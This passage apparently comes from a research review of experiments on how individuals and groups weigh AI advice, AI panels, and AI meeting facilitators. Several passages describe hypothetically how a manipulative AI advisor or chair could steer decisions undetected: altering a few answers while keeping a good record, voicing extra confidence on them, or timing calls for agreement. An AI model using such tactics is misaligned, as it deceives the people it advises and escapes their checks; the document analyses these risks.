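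The most accurate advisor's answers raised participants' accuracy by 17 percentage points, but they still finished 4 points below the advisor itself. They could have done better by copying it every time, and better still by combining its answers with their own as the model did. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares them to someone who accepts that an advisor knows more on average, but too often thinks "not in this particular case".

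People who respond too little to accuracy also give bad advisors too much weight. By the estimates in the table, when an advisor is 20 points less accurate than the participant, its weight falls by only about 0.06. The 40-point accuracy gap between the best and worst advisors changes the weight by about 0.12, less than the 0.31 difference Wang and Du found between a supposed expert and a supposed novice, although the expert's estimates in that experiment were also better. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but a word like "expert" may well influence people more than an accurate percentage does.

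A second kind of information is what the advisor can see. Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025), in *Seeing Things Differently*, had people estimate the number of objects in pictures of a jar taken from different angles. Disks are easiest to count from the side and upright cylinders from above. People understood this. When 200 of them chose between pairs of views, they tended to pick the view from which another group had made smaller errors.

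In the main experiment, 275 people estimated the contents of each jar. They then saw an advisor's estimate and an empty jar shown from the advisor's angle, and could revise their answer. They gave the advice more weight when the advisor's view was better relative to their own. So they were comparing the two views, not just reacting to how hard the question looked from their own angle.

Participants still gave the advice less weight than would have been best, whichever view was better. The exact size of the shortfall is uncertain because Kumar and colleagues calculated the best weight for each answer from the true number of objects, which no participant knew.

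The same experiment isolated the effect of calling an advisor an AI. All the advice came from people in an earlier session, but 75 participants believed that it came from an AI and the other 200 believed that it came from a person. Participants gave the advice a mean weight of 0.46 to 0.49, depending on the type of object, if they thought it came from an AI, and 0.38 or 0.39 if they thought it came from a person. The AI label increased the weight by about 0.09 without changing the quality of the advice.

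When the advisor was honest, this extra weight helped by bringing people closer to the best weight. But it came from a belief about AI in general, so people would have given the same extra weight to an AI that was bad at counting or had a reason to mislead them.

### Agreement among several AI advisors

People often take agreement as evidence, because independent advisors are more likely to agree on a right answer than on a particular wrong one. Psychologists call this informational influence. People may also go along with a majority to avoid standing out, which is called normative influence. An AI provider can now present one person with several advisors at almost no cost, so it matters whether AI advisors influence people in either way.

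NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025) describes an experiment by Tianqi Song and colleagues at the National University of Singapore. The 94 participants discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents they knew to be AIs. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. The arguments were the same however many agents presented them, so any stronger effect from several agents had to come from their number.

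People changed their opinions more when three agents disagreed with them than when one did. On a six-point scale, they moved about half a point toward the three agents and slightly away from the single one. Five agents were less persuasive than three, perhaps because people resisted what felt like a coordinated push, but with only about 30 people in each group, the difference could be chance. In *The More, The Stronger?* (2025), where people discussed two paintings, five agents changed opinions more than one. The share of participants who reported feeling pressure to agree rose from 3 percent with one agent to 12 percent with three and 20 percent with five.

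Opinions on video games aren't right or wrong, so this experiment can't show whether people followed the agents when the agents were mistaken. Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment can show this because its questions had correct answers. Each of 348 people in Japan answered one question about 50 cases: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. For each case, participants made a first prediction, saw predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final prediction. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70 percent), while the participants' first predictions were right 64 percent of the time.

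Three AIs helped more than one. Final accuracy on income rose from 70.6 percent with one AI to 73.7 percent with three, and median accuracy on dating from about 64 to 68 percent. There was no detectable gain on reoffending, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. The following rate, measured here against the AI majority, did not rise significantly with the number of AIs either. It depended far more on whether the AIs agreed with one another:

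| Following rate | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three AIs, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three AIs, split 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five AIs, split 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, split 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

If the AIs made independent errors and each was right 70 percent of the time, three that agreed would be right 93 percent of the time. A 2–1 or 3–2 majority would be right 70 percent of the time, the same as a single AI, because each dissenting vote cancels a majority vote, leaving one. On those assumptions, people were right to follow unanimous panels more, but had no reason to follow a 3–2 majority less than a single AI. Split cases may have been harder than average, though, which would justify some of people's caution.

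Unanimous panels could also lead people to abandon correct answers. When all three AIs were wrong about someone's income and the participant was initially right, the participant kept the right answer 21 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when the AIs were split. The figures were 42 and 75 percent for reoffending, and 32 and 65 percent for dating.

On income, this deference seems not to have helped people. When they had disagreed with a unanimous panel of three, their final predictions were right 57 percent of the time. They adopted the panel's answer in 90 percent of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 21 percent of the cases where it was wrong. These averages imply that the panel was right in about half of the disputed cases. The calculation is rough because it combines averages over different participants, but it is consistent with the finding that unanimous panels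 of three did not detectably improve accuracy on income, though they did on the other two tasks.

Tsuchiya and Baba also gave some panels of three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone. This had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the advice. However, people felt a stronger sense of deciding for themselves on the income task, and found the AIs more useful on the dating task.

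How agreement develops can matter too. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss one factual claim and one question of values with three agents, all running GPT-4o. For some participants, all three agents opposed their view from the start. For others, only one agent did, or one did at first and the other two joined it later.

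On the factual claims, participants changed their opinions fastest, and their confidence rose early, when all three agents disagreed with them from the start. When the agents switched sides one at a time, confidence rose later but ended higher than with a single dissenter. Some participants took the growing agreement as accumulating evidence, although the researchers had planned every switch. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

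*Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that a single dissenter had less immediate influence but sometimes led to slower and deeper changes of opinion. Other participants noticed that the agents sounded scripted, suspected coordination, and held their original view more firmly, so staged agreement can backfire if it is clumsy.

These experiments involved one person at a time. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied mixed groups of people and AI agents, and also found that the agents' influence depended partly on whether the agents initially agreed with one another.

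### Why copies of one model add little evidence

Agreement among three AIs is strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. If all three are copies of a model that is right 70 percent of the time, and they always give the same answer, that answer is still right only 70 percent of the time.

Real copies usually vary a little, because a language model picks its words partly at random. Running it several times averages out the random part of its error but leaves the part that comes from its training. For numerical estimates, the effect depends on the correlation between the advisors' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If n equally accurate advisors have errors with a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

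n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent advisors. With a correlation of 0.8, five copies are worth about 1.2 independent advisors, and no number of copies is worth more than 1.25.

Suppose again that a committee member is typically off by 10 points and the AI by 5. The best weight for one AI's answer is 0.80. For the average of five independent AIs it is 0.95, but for five copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.83, so seeing answers from five copies instead of one should hardly change what the member does.

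Different models may also share errors, for instance if they were trained on the same inaccurate reports. The formula applies to them too, so a team can't tell how many independent opinions it has by counting the company names on a screen.

The problem is worse if someone has secretly instructed every copy to favour the same contractor, because all the copies then have the same bias. Averaging their answers makes the panel look more consistent by reducing random errors, but it leaves the bias intact.

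Users can't easily see whether advisors are independent. Lee and Lee warn that people may assume each agent has checked a claim for itself when several are only repeating one source. Tsuchiya and Baba describe earlier work on social issues in which people did not take agreement among AIs as a sign of reliability. In their own experiment, where the questions had right and wrong answers, some participants did treat agreement that way. One wrote that when the AIs kept disagreeing with them, the majority seemed more likely to be correct.

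### Advice that matches one's own view

When advice agrees with a person's first choice, the person has no reason to change it, so the advice can affect their confidence but not their accuracy.

Some increase may be justified. If a person is right 64 percent of the time, an AI is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will be right in about 81 percent of the cases where they agree on a choice between two options. If the person also makes every mistake that the AI makes, the figure is only 68 percent. The reassurance users should take from agreement therefore depends on how independent the errors are, which users can't see.

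Tsuchiya and Baba's results show that advice can affect confidence and accuracy differently. In the income task, unanimous panels of three raised confidence from 3.90 to 4.41 on a scale from 0 to 6, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The following rate and the share of final answers that matched the panel's imply that participants had already agreed with these panels in about four cases out of five, so the panels were mostly confirming what they thought. Split panels of three lowered confidence on all three tasks, yet accuracy improved on all of them.

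Feeling surer after receiving advice is therefore a poor guide to whether the advice helped. A manipulative advisor can also influence a person who already favours the option it wants. By agreeing, it can make the person harder for anyone else to persuade, and this influence wouldn't show up in the weight given to advice or the rate of following it.

### What an advisor can show without being accurate

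An inaccurate advisor can still sound confident, claim expertise, carry the label "AI" or have several copies that agree with it. A good track record is harder to fake when people can check the answers, but it measures average accuracy and can hide a few altered answers, as in the earlier example of an AI that alters five in a hundred. An advisor's access to relevant information helps people judge its advice if someone else confirms that access. If only the advisor says that it has seen the contractor's full accounts, that is another claim to expertise.

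People who track an advisor's accuracy will eventually notice if its confidence doesn't match. But an advisor could earn their trust by matching its confidence to its accuracy on questions where it has no stake, then express high confidence in the few answers it has altered, which would hardly change its average confidence or its record. The estimates from Zonca and colleagues suggest that 20 extra points of confidence in a single answer would increase its weight by at most 0.10, and probably less, since their participants responded mainly to their own confidence. If the advice were 30 points from the person's first answer, that would move the final answer by at most 3 more points.

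## Whether groups give AI advice more or less weight than individuals do

A committee could be harder to sway than its members alone, because they can check one another's reasoning, or easier, because an advisor can settle their disagreements. Most experiments that compare groups with individuals used human advice and groups of only two people. The few that used AI advice produced opposite results.

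### Pairs and human advice

For several years, *The Cost of Collaboration* (Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller, 2012) was the only published comparison of how individuals and groups weigh advice. Individuals and pairs estimated percentages, such as the share of households that own pets, then saw the estimates of another individual or pair and could revise their own. Individuals gave this advice a mean weight of 0.323, and pairs gave it 0.195.

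Pairs were also more confident in their first estimates, and Minson and Mueller concluded that this confidence led them to use the advice less. If the pairs had given the advice as much weight as individuals did, their final estimates would have been significantly more accurate.

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, suggested a reason in a 2011 discussion of the work on the website Cognition and Culture. Two people who have just reached an answer through discussion know the reasons for it but not the advisor's reasons, so neither can easily argue for the advice. If Mercier is right, advice should carry more weight when it arrives before the pair has settled on an answer.

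### Whether pairs are right to use advice less

Three psychologists at German universities objected that pairs should give advice less weight. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has half the error variance of one person's. By the formula given earlier, the best weight on one equally accurate advisor is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third, compared with one half for someone deciding alone. The critics compared the weights in the 2012 experiment with this benchmark:

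| Judge | Advisor | Best weight if all errors are independent | Actual weight | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Individual | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Individual | Pair | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Pair | Individual | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Pair | Pair | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

On this measure, pairs discounted advice no more than individuals did. Both mistakenly gave a pair's advice hardly any more weight than one person's. People responded much more strongly to agreement in the experiments with panels of AIs described earlier, perhaps because they could see each AI's answer. A pair's joint estimate is a single number, so it doesn't show how closely the two people agreed.

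Minson and Mueller replied that their pairs did not combine two independent estimates, because the members started talking before either wrote anything down. The pairs' errors were about 17 percent larger than the errors from averaging the estimates of two people who had worked separately. Using the correct answers, Minson and Mueller calculated that pairs would have needed to give an individual's advice a weight of 0.529, far more than one third.

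The formula can show how much this objection matters. If the errors of the two members have a correlation of r, and the advisor's errors are unrelated to theirs, the best weight on the advice is

(1 + r) / (3 + r)

This is one third when r is 0, 0.43 when r is 0.5, and one half when r is 1.

How much weight a pair should give advice also depends on the source of its shared error. If one member's first number pulls the other's toward it, an outside advisor doesn't share the resulting error and can help correct it. But if nearly everyone overestimates pet ownership, the advisor probably does too. An error that all three people share stays in the final answer however they weight the estimates, so the best weight for the advice remains one third. Even a pair that is hardly more accurate than an individual should therefore sometimes give advice less weight than an individual should.

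### What the replication settled

The German researchers later ran three experiments with 799 students, using the original questions and some new ones. In the second and third experiments, they added pairs whose members each wrote down an estimate before talking.

| | Individuals | Pairs who talked at once | Pairs whose members first answered alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, experiment 1 | 0.36 | 0.23 | not tested |
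| Weight of advice, experiment 2 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Weight of advice, experiment 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Average error on the original questions, in percentage points | 16.2 | 15.3 | 14.2 |

Pairs gave advice less weight than individuals did in all three experiments. On average, their weight was almost exactly two thirds of the individuals' weight, which is also the ratio between the benchmarks of one third for pairs and one half for individuals. Pairs seem to understand that they need advice less than one person does, but they still give it less weight than their benchmark, by the same proportion as individuals do.

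Pairs don't seem to notice when working together hasn't made them more accurate. On the original questions in the first experiment, pairs and individuals were equally accurate, yet pairs gave the advice a weight of 0.22 and individuals gave it 0.34. Pairs who started discussing immediately were less accurate overall than pairs whose members first answered alone, but they did not use advice significantly more. The researchers concluded that pairs act on a general belief that two heads are better than one, without allowing for how much one member has influenced the other.

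The results partly supported both sides of the dispute. Pairs who discuss a question from the start are more accurate than individuals, so they have some reason to give advice less weight. But they are less accurate than pairs whose members first answer alone, so they should give it more weight than those pairs do. Confidence mattered less than Minson and Mueller had thought. Pairs were more confident than individuals in all three experiments, but in the combined data this accounted for only about a tenth of the difference in how much weight they gave advice.

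The German researchers also proposed a rule for larger groups. A group of n people would give one advisor a weight of

1 / (n + 1) × (individual weight / 0.5)

The first term gives every person, including the advisor, equal weight. The second reduces the advisor's share in the same proportion as individuals discount advice. For the three-member committee in the earlier example, whose members each gave the AI a weight of 0.4, the rule predicts a group weight of 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2. If the committee had agreed on 40 percent before seeing the AI's 60, it would have settled on 44, compared with the 48 it reached when members adjusted their own figures separately and averaged them.

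The rule fits pairs, but the researchers did not test it on larger groups, where a majority can outvote a minority. It also describes only groups that have agreed on an answer before they receive advice, as all the pairs in these experiments had.

### Advice before the group agrees

Larson, Tindale and Yoon (2020), in *Advice taking by groups*, tested whether groups resist advice because of that agreement. Individuals and pairs gave percentage answers to 15 general knowledge questions and received advice on each. Half of the pairs had to reach a joint answer before seeing the advice, and the researchers prevented the other half from doing so.

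Larson and colleagues predicted that pairs who had agreed would discount advice more than individuals do, and that pairs who had not agreed, and whose members started far apart, would discount it less than individuals do. Members of the second kind of pair know that at least one of them must be wrong, and they can use the advice to choose between their answers or find a compromise.

According to the study's abstract, the results supported most of its five hypotheses, but the abstract gives no advice weights and does not identify which hypotheses held. Larson and colleagues attribute the results to "cognitive closure", meaning that people who have worked to reach an agreement want the question to stay settled. This explanation makes sense only if agreeing first did reduce the use of advice, and it gives weaker support to the prediction about pairs who still disagree.

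Yoon, Larson and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Epistemic motivation facilitates advice seeking and utilization by groups* that groups seek and use advice more when their members are motivated to understand the question well.

Not every experiment finds a difference between groups and individuals. In *The benefits of advice utilization from outgroups* (2025), football fans predicted the result of a game, alone or in pairs, after hearing from a fan of their own team or of the opposing team. Pairs used the advice about as much as individuals did. Two fans of the same team are likely to share a hopeful bias that an opposing fan lacks, so they have good reason to give that fan's advice more than a third of the weight, though the experiment can't show whether the fans reasoned this way.

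### AI advice on reoffending

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison with an AI advisor in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* Online participants read short profiles of real criminal defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. The advice came from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that several US states have used. All participants first practised on eight defendants and learned whether each had reoffended, so they could see that COMPAS was right about five of them.

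Then 93 people judged six more defendants alone, while 233 people did so in 92 groups. The researchers aimed for groups of three, but some members dropped out or stopped responding, which left 49 groups of three and 43 of two. Group members talked in a text chat and had to agree on each answer. The AI's prediction was on the screen from the start and was also the first message in the chat, so nobody recorded an answer before seeing it.

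| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 60% | 73% |
| Matched it when the AI was right | 63% | 76% |
| Matched it when the AI was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Final answer was correct | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups sided with the AI, COMPAS, more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. This made little difference to their accuracy, because COMPAS was right on only 57 percent of the profiles in the pool. Accepting more of its wrong answers mostly cancelled the gain from accepting more of its right ones.

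In the chat logs, some groups opened by saying whether they agreed with the AI's prediction. Some members cited the AI to support their own view, and others used it to end a disagreement, as when one person wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". Some groups never mentioned the AI.

Breaking ties this way could explain most of the difference between groups and individuals, even if no member deferred more than a person working alone. Suppose each member independently sides with the AI 60 percent of the time, as the individuals did. Groups of three that go with the majority will then side with the AI 65 percent of the time. Groups of two that choose the AI's answer whenever they disagree will side with it 84 percent of the time. With 49 groups of three and 43 of two, the average is 74 percent, almost the same as the 73 percent that Chiang and colleagues found. If the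 divided pairs had tossed a coin instead, the average would have been 63 percent.

The same calculation gives 77 percent when the AI was right and 65 percent when it was wrong, also close to the actual figures. This match doesn't prove that groups decided this way, because members who see the same profile don't form independent opinions, and the chat logs are only examples, not a count of how often the AI broke a tie.

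Another finding counts against the explanation that groups use the AI mainly to break ties. Before the experiment, participants judged a set of defendants without the AI, which showed how much race and the seriousness of the charge affected their predictions. Groups whose members differed more in how much these factors affected them relied on the AI less. Members who judge cases differently should disagree more often, so if groups used the AI mainly to break ties, these groups should have relied on it more. The finding also fits poorly with the prediction that divided pairs are more open to advice. However, it comes from an exploratory analysis, and people who weigh race and charges differently may still agree about a particular defendant.

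The comparison is also weaker because participants were not assigned entirely at random. Of the 93 people who worked alone, 22 did so only because the researchers could not find them a group within five minutes. However, the two sets of participants had performed similarly in the practice round.

### AI advice on logic puzzles

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found the opposite pattern. They had 46 master's students solve 19 multiple-choice logic puzzles, either alone or in in-person groups of four. For each puzzle, a simulated chatbot gave an answer the researchers had written in advance, with a short explanation. The chatbot was right on the first nine puzzles, to build trust, and wrong on six of the last ten.

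All the students first answered each puzzle privately. Those working alone then saw the AI's answer and made a final choice. Some groups saw the AI's answer before talking for two minutes. The others talked for a minute, agreed on an answer, saw the AI's answer, and had one more minute to decide.

| | First answers correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that saw the AI's answer before talking | 57.9% | 78.9% |
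| Groups that talked before seeing the AI's answer | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Individuals | not given | 69.1% |
| AI alone | 68.4% | not applicable |

For groups, the first figure combines the members' private answers, weighted by their confidence. The groups that saw the AI's answer before talking solved an average of 15 puzzles, two more than the AI, so on average they must have solved at least two of the six it got wrong.

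Natali and colleagues measured deference by counting how often people who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Groups did this significantly less often than individuals. The researchers also counted how often people kept a wrong answer after the AI gave the right one, and found no significant difference between groups and individuals. So groups resisted bad advice better without clearly rejecting more good advice. Yet they reported more trust in the AI afterwards than individuals did.

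This experiment is far too small to settle the question. The paper reports six groups, but its results add up only if there were seven, three of one type and four of the other. The AI gave each group six wrong answers, so seven groups would have made 42 decisions in which it could mislead them. The measure includes only decisions in which the group started with the right answer. If groups were initially right about as often on these puzzles as on the rest, that leaves about two dozen decisions.

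The measure also mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of discussion. In groups that saw the AI's answer before talking, the "first answer" was a weighted average of members' private answers, and the group gave its final answer after two minutes of discussion. A member who could explain the right answer may have kept the group from making a mistake that the AI would otherwise have caused. That benefits the group, but it doesn't mean that individual members gave the AI less weight.

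### Why the results conflict

The two experiments gave the advice at different times. The groups that judged defendants saw the AI's prediction before they had formed a view, while the students each committed to an answer before seeing the advice. In each experiment, individuals got the advice at the same stage as groups did, so timing can explain the conflicting results only if it matters more to groups than to people working alone.

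Research on human advice gives some reason to think that the weight a group gives AI advice depends on whether its members have already agreed on an answer. Pairs that had agreed gave advice roughly two thirds of the weight that individuals gave it, and Larson and colleagues attribute such resistance to the agreement itself. A group that has not agreed still needs to reach a decision, and adopting the AI's answer is one way to do so.

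Natali and colleagues also directly compared groups that talked before seeing the AI's answer with groups that saw it first. The groups that talked first were misled less often but kept more of their own wrong answers, which fits the timing explanation. However, the comparison involves only seven groups, three of one type and four of the other, and those that talked first had one minute to consider the AI's answer, while the others had two.

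Having members answer privately first may not be enough to protect a group. In the German experiments, pairs whose members first answered alone used advice about as much as pairs who began by talking. Both kinds of pair had agreed on a joint answer before the advice arrived, so that agreement may affect how much they use advice more than the private answers do.

The difference between the tasks may also explain the conflict. A student who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can show that a defendant will reoffend, so a group that disagrees about a defendant may be more likely to turn to the AI. In the puzzle experiment, a minute of discussion without the AI cut the groups' errors from 38 to 32. The groups that judged defendants were not significantly more accurate than individuals, which suggests that discussion helped them little.

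In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) found that pairs disagreed with an AI more often when their task was more complex or uncertain. This suggests that groups don't simply turn to the AI whenever a question is hard to settle. In the study, 256 people worked in pairs to pick the best of ten travel routes. Each pair decided, saw the AI's advice and decided again. Some pairs had to consider eight factors instead of four, and some received only probabilities or ranges for things like traffic and weather.

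This result doesn't rule out the task as an explanation. The pairs had already made a joint decision before the AI's advice arrived, so they did not need its help to reach one. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju also did not test people working alone, so their experiment can't show whether difficulty affects groups differently from individuals.

The two experiments also measured different things. The 73 percent for groups that judged defendants is a rate of final agreement with the AI, not a following rate. The puzzle experiment counted only cases in which people started out right and the AI was wrong. Groups could score higher than individuals on the first measure and lower on the second, as in this invented example of 100 choices:

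| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Would have agreed with the AI without seeing its advice | 50 | 68 |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 10 of the other 50 | 5 of the other 32 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Following rate | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Groups might well agree with the AI more than individuals do even before seeing its advice. If the same fact, such as a long criminal record, influences both COMPAS and most people, a majority vote will produce the popular answer more often than a single person does, and that answer is likely to match COMPAS's. Chiang and colleagues didn't test groups without the AI, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the agreement came from its advice. Based on the chat logs, at least some of it probably did.

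Timing is the best-supported of the three explanations because it also fits the results of the experiments with human advice. But no experiment with AI advice has isolated the effect of timing. The two AI experiments with conflicting results also differ in group size, in whether people talked in person or by text, and in how reliable the AI had seemed at the start. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same questions to groups and individuals, with and without an AI, and vary whether the AI's answer arrives before or after the group has agreed.

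Manipulation risk depends a good deal on whether groups give AI advice more or less weight than individuals do. Under the rule that fits pairs, if two committee members would each give an AI a weight of 0.4 when deciding alone, they would give it about 0.27 as a pair that has already agreed. A hidden bias of 10 points in the AI's advice would then move their decision by 2.7 points instead of 4. But if the pair is divided between two contractors and uses the AI to break the tie, the AI needs to convince only one member. If it could persuade each person separately 60 percent of the time, it would get its way in 84 percent of decisions.

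## How an AI that takes part in the discussion changes what a group decides

The weight of advice and the following rate can measure an advisor's influence only if the advisor recommends something. An AI that chairs a meeting, summarises it or joins in as a teammate may never make a recommendation, so researchers have to measure its influence by comparing what groups decide with and without it.

Suppose an AI chairs the meeting at which the committee chooses between two road contractors. It can repeat one member's proposal and leave out another's, or ask about one contractor's late deliveries but not the other's. It can also talk so much that the members have little time to answer one another.

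The AI can also choose when to call for agreement. Suppose that at each of three points in the meeting, the committee is equally likely to favour either contractor, whatever it favoured before. If the AI always calls for agreement at the third point, each contractor wins half the time. If it calls for agreement as soon as its preferred contractor is ahead, its preferred contractor wins 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent of the time. Real preferences are more stable, so the advantage would be smaller, but the AI could gain it without making a false statement or recommending anyone.

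### The charity experiments

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested how AI facilitators affect groups that are dividing real money. The 879 participants worked in groups of three, and their decisions determined how nine charities shared $7,200. Each group completed three rounds, each covering three of the charities. Members first divided the budget privately, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then divided it privately again. The average of their final answers counted as the group's decision. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the donations.

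The first experiment, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each model had a short instruction to help the group explore its options and agree on an exact split. The second experiment, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two styles of facilitation against having no facilitator. One version summarised the members' views. The other stepped in when it detected a problem, such as a silent member or an agreement reached without reasons. Both versions had instructions to stay neutral and not introduce their own ideas. Participants knew when an AI was present.

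Neither style of facilitator made groups agree significantly more. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose during the discussion by 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 points with the one that summarised and 7.1 points with the one that spotted problems. Facilitators had little room to increase agreement, since at least half of the discussions without one ended in complete agreement.

Facilitated and unfacilitated groups did agree on different allocations. Groups with the problem-spotting facilitator gave Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget than unfacilitated groups did, and groups with the summarising facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. A charity gets a third of a round's budget on average, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of a typical share. In the first experiment, groups with Gemini gave more to an animal welfare charity than unfacilitated groups did, but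 this comparison is weaker because the first experiment had no unfacilitated groups of its own.

Participants preferred the rounds with a facilitator. They mentioned inclusion 196 times when explaining why, saying for example that the AI made sure everyone was heard. But when they rated each round separately, they reported feeling no more heard with a facilitator (4.4 out of 5) than without one (4.5), and turns were no more evenly distributed among members. An organisation that checked only agreement and satisfaction would have missed the change in donations.

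### How restating a proposal could move money

Parisi and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the transcripts. The facilitators often repeated the splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones. Repeating a split can anchor the discussion to it and make it seem more legitimate.

In one discussion from the first experiment, three people divided money between two animal charities and one for orphans. One member had chosen 40 percent for each animal charity and 20 percent for the orphans. Another had given the orphans nothing but was willing to change. Gemini summarised both splits. The first member then offered to raise both animal charities to 50 percent, and Gemini asked whether the group would accept 50, 50 and 0. It asked the other two by name to confirm, and declared a unanimous decision less than three minutes after the discussion began. Gemini had also asked twice whether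 anyone wanted to give the orphans something. All three members had favoured animals from the start, so they might have reached the same split without Gemini.

A discussion about Global Fund for Women shows how a facilitator can draw attention to one idea. All three members had given this charity the largest share, between 40 and 60 percent. One then suggested dividing the money equally while somehow prioritising women and the rainforest. The problem-spotting facilitator called this "an interesting principle" and asked the others to respond. Time ran out before they settled on a split.

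Restating unusual proposals doesn't fully explain the results. It should raise or lower a charity's share depending on the proposals, so it would explain a consistent fall only if most of them gave the charity a low share. Parisi and colleagues also observed this restating particularly in the summarising facilitator, but the shift was larger with the problem-spotting one.

The two styles also handled agreement differently. The problem-spotting facilitator's most common diagnosis, made 636 times, was that a group had agreed too quickly or without giving reasons. It usually responded by checking whether the members really agreed. This is good practice if the facilitator does it every time, but a manipulative facilitator could question only the agreements that didn't serve its aim.

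An AI facilitator with less specific instructions can easily become an advisor. GPT-5 mini opened one discussion by offering three splits, and a member chose the one labelled "urgent need". The model then averaged the members' proposals and asked them to reply "accept".

### How much the charity results can support

The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and Parisi and colleagues did not size the experiment to detect such shifts. With nine charities and two styles, there are 18 comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance. The results for Global Fund for Women passed a much stricter test, since a difference that large would occur less than one time in a thousand if facilitation had no effect.

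That figure may be too low if the test counted people rather than groups. Only about 75 groups per condition discussed Global Fund for Women, once each, and their members usually ended up agreeing, so a group's three answers are closer to one observation than to three. If groups' allocations had a standard deviation of 15 points, the probability of a difference of at least 5.5 points arising by chance would be about 0.0001 when counting people but 0.03 when counting groups. With 18 comparisons, a result of 0.03 would not be surprising. Both styles shifted the charity's share in the same direction, which is only partial confirmation because both were compared with the same unfacilitated groups.

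No facilitator in these experiments had a hidden aim. The figures compare a supposedly neutral AI with no AI, so they are not group shifts. They suggest that a facilitator can change a group's decision by accident, but they don't show how far it could do so on purpose. The rules may also have made the groups easier to sway. Members gained influence by agreeing, so they had a reason to accept whichever split seemed closest to agreement.

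### Which facts come up

An AI that asks questions influences which facts a group hears. In a scenario from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a team had to choose a safe station. The driver of the lead truck had heard an alert about a dam upstream but had not connected it with the decision. When Claude Opus 5.5 asked for news about river levels, the driver reported the alert. It ruled out the riverside station, and the team chose the only safe one. If Claude had asked about something else, the driver might not have mentioned the alert.

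Researchers study this problem with hidden profile tasks, in which a group can identify the best option only if members share facts that each holds alone. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 five-person groups each chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Across all 30 facts about the cities, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, counting one point for each advantage and minus one for each drawback. But each member saw only some of the facts, and on those the runner-up scored 3 and the best city only 1 or 2.

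The groups had ten minutes to decide. Some had no help, and some saw a single reminder to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either another participant or GPT-4o. The facilitators had no information about the cities. Their instructions were to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons.

| | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
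| Every member shared at least one fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| Group would have chosen it by adding up the pros and cons it mentioned | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts than groups without help. This may be because GPT-4o put pressure on quiet members. It addressed someone by name in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for human facilitators.

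The extra facts did not detectably improve decisions. The difference between 31 and 23 percent could easily be chance, because with 70 groups in each of these conditions, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 23 points to a rise of about 7. Even if groups had simply added up the pros and cons, the extra facts would have raised the share choosing the best city only from 60 to 63 percent.

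The groups' main difficulty was using the facts they had. They gave nearly twice as much weight to information about the runner-up, which had looked best to every member at first, as to information about the best city. A facilitator that only draws out facts may therefore struggle to overturn a preference that the members share. A facilitator that secretly aims to preserve that preference may need to do very little.

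An AI that has the facts itself can have much more influence. In an experiment reported in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025), 81 student teams at German universities chose one of four candidates for a pilot's job. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. Every member knew the same 16 of the 40 facts, most of which made the best candidate look worse than the others. The remaining 24 were divided among the members.

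Some teams of three had no AI. Others could consult "Alex", a chatbot running GPT-3.5, which had all 40 facts and recommended the best candidate. In a third set, Alex replaced one of the three members, had only that member's share of the facts, and recommended a wrong candidate. The researchers didn't tell the teams how many of the facts Alex had.

| | No AI | AI with all the facts | AI with some of the facts |
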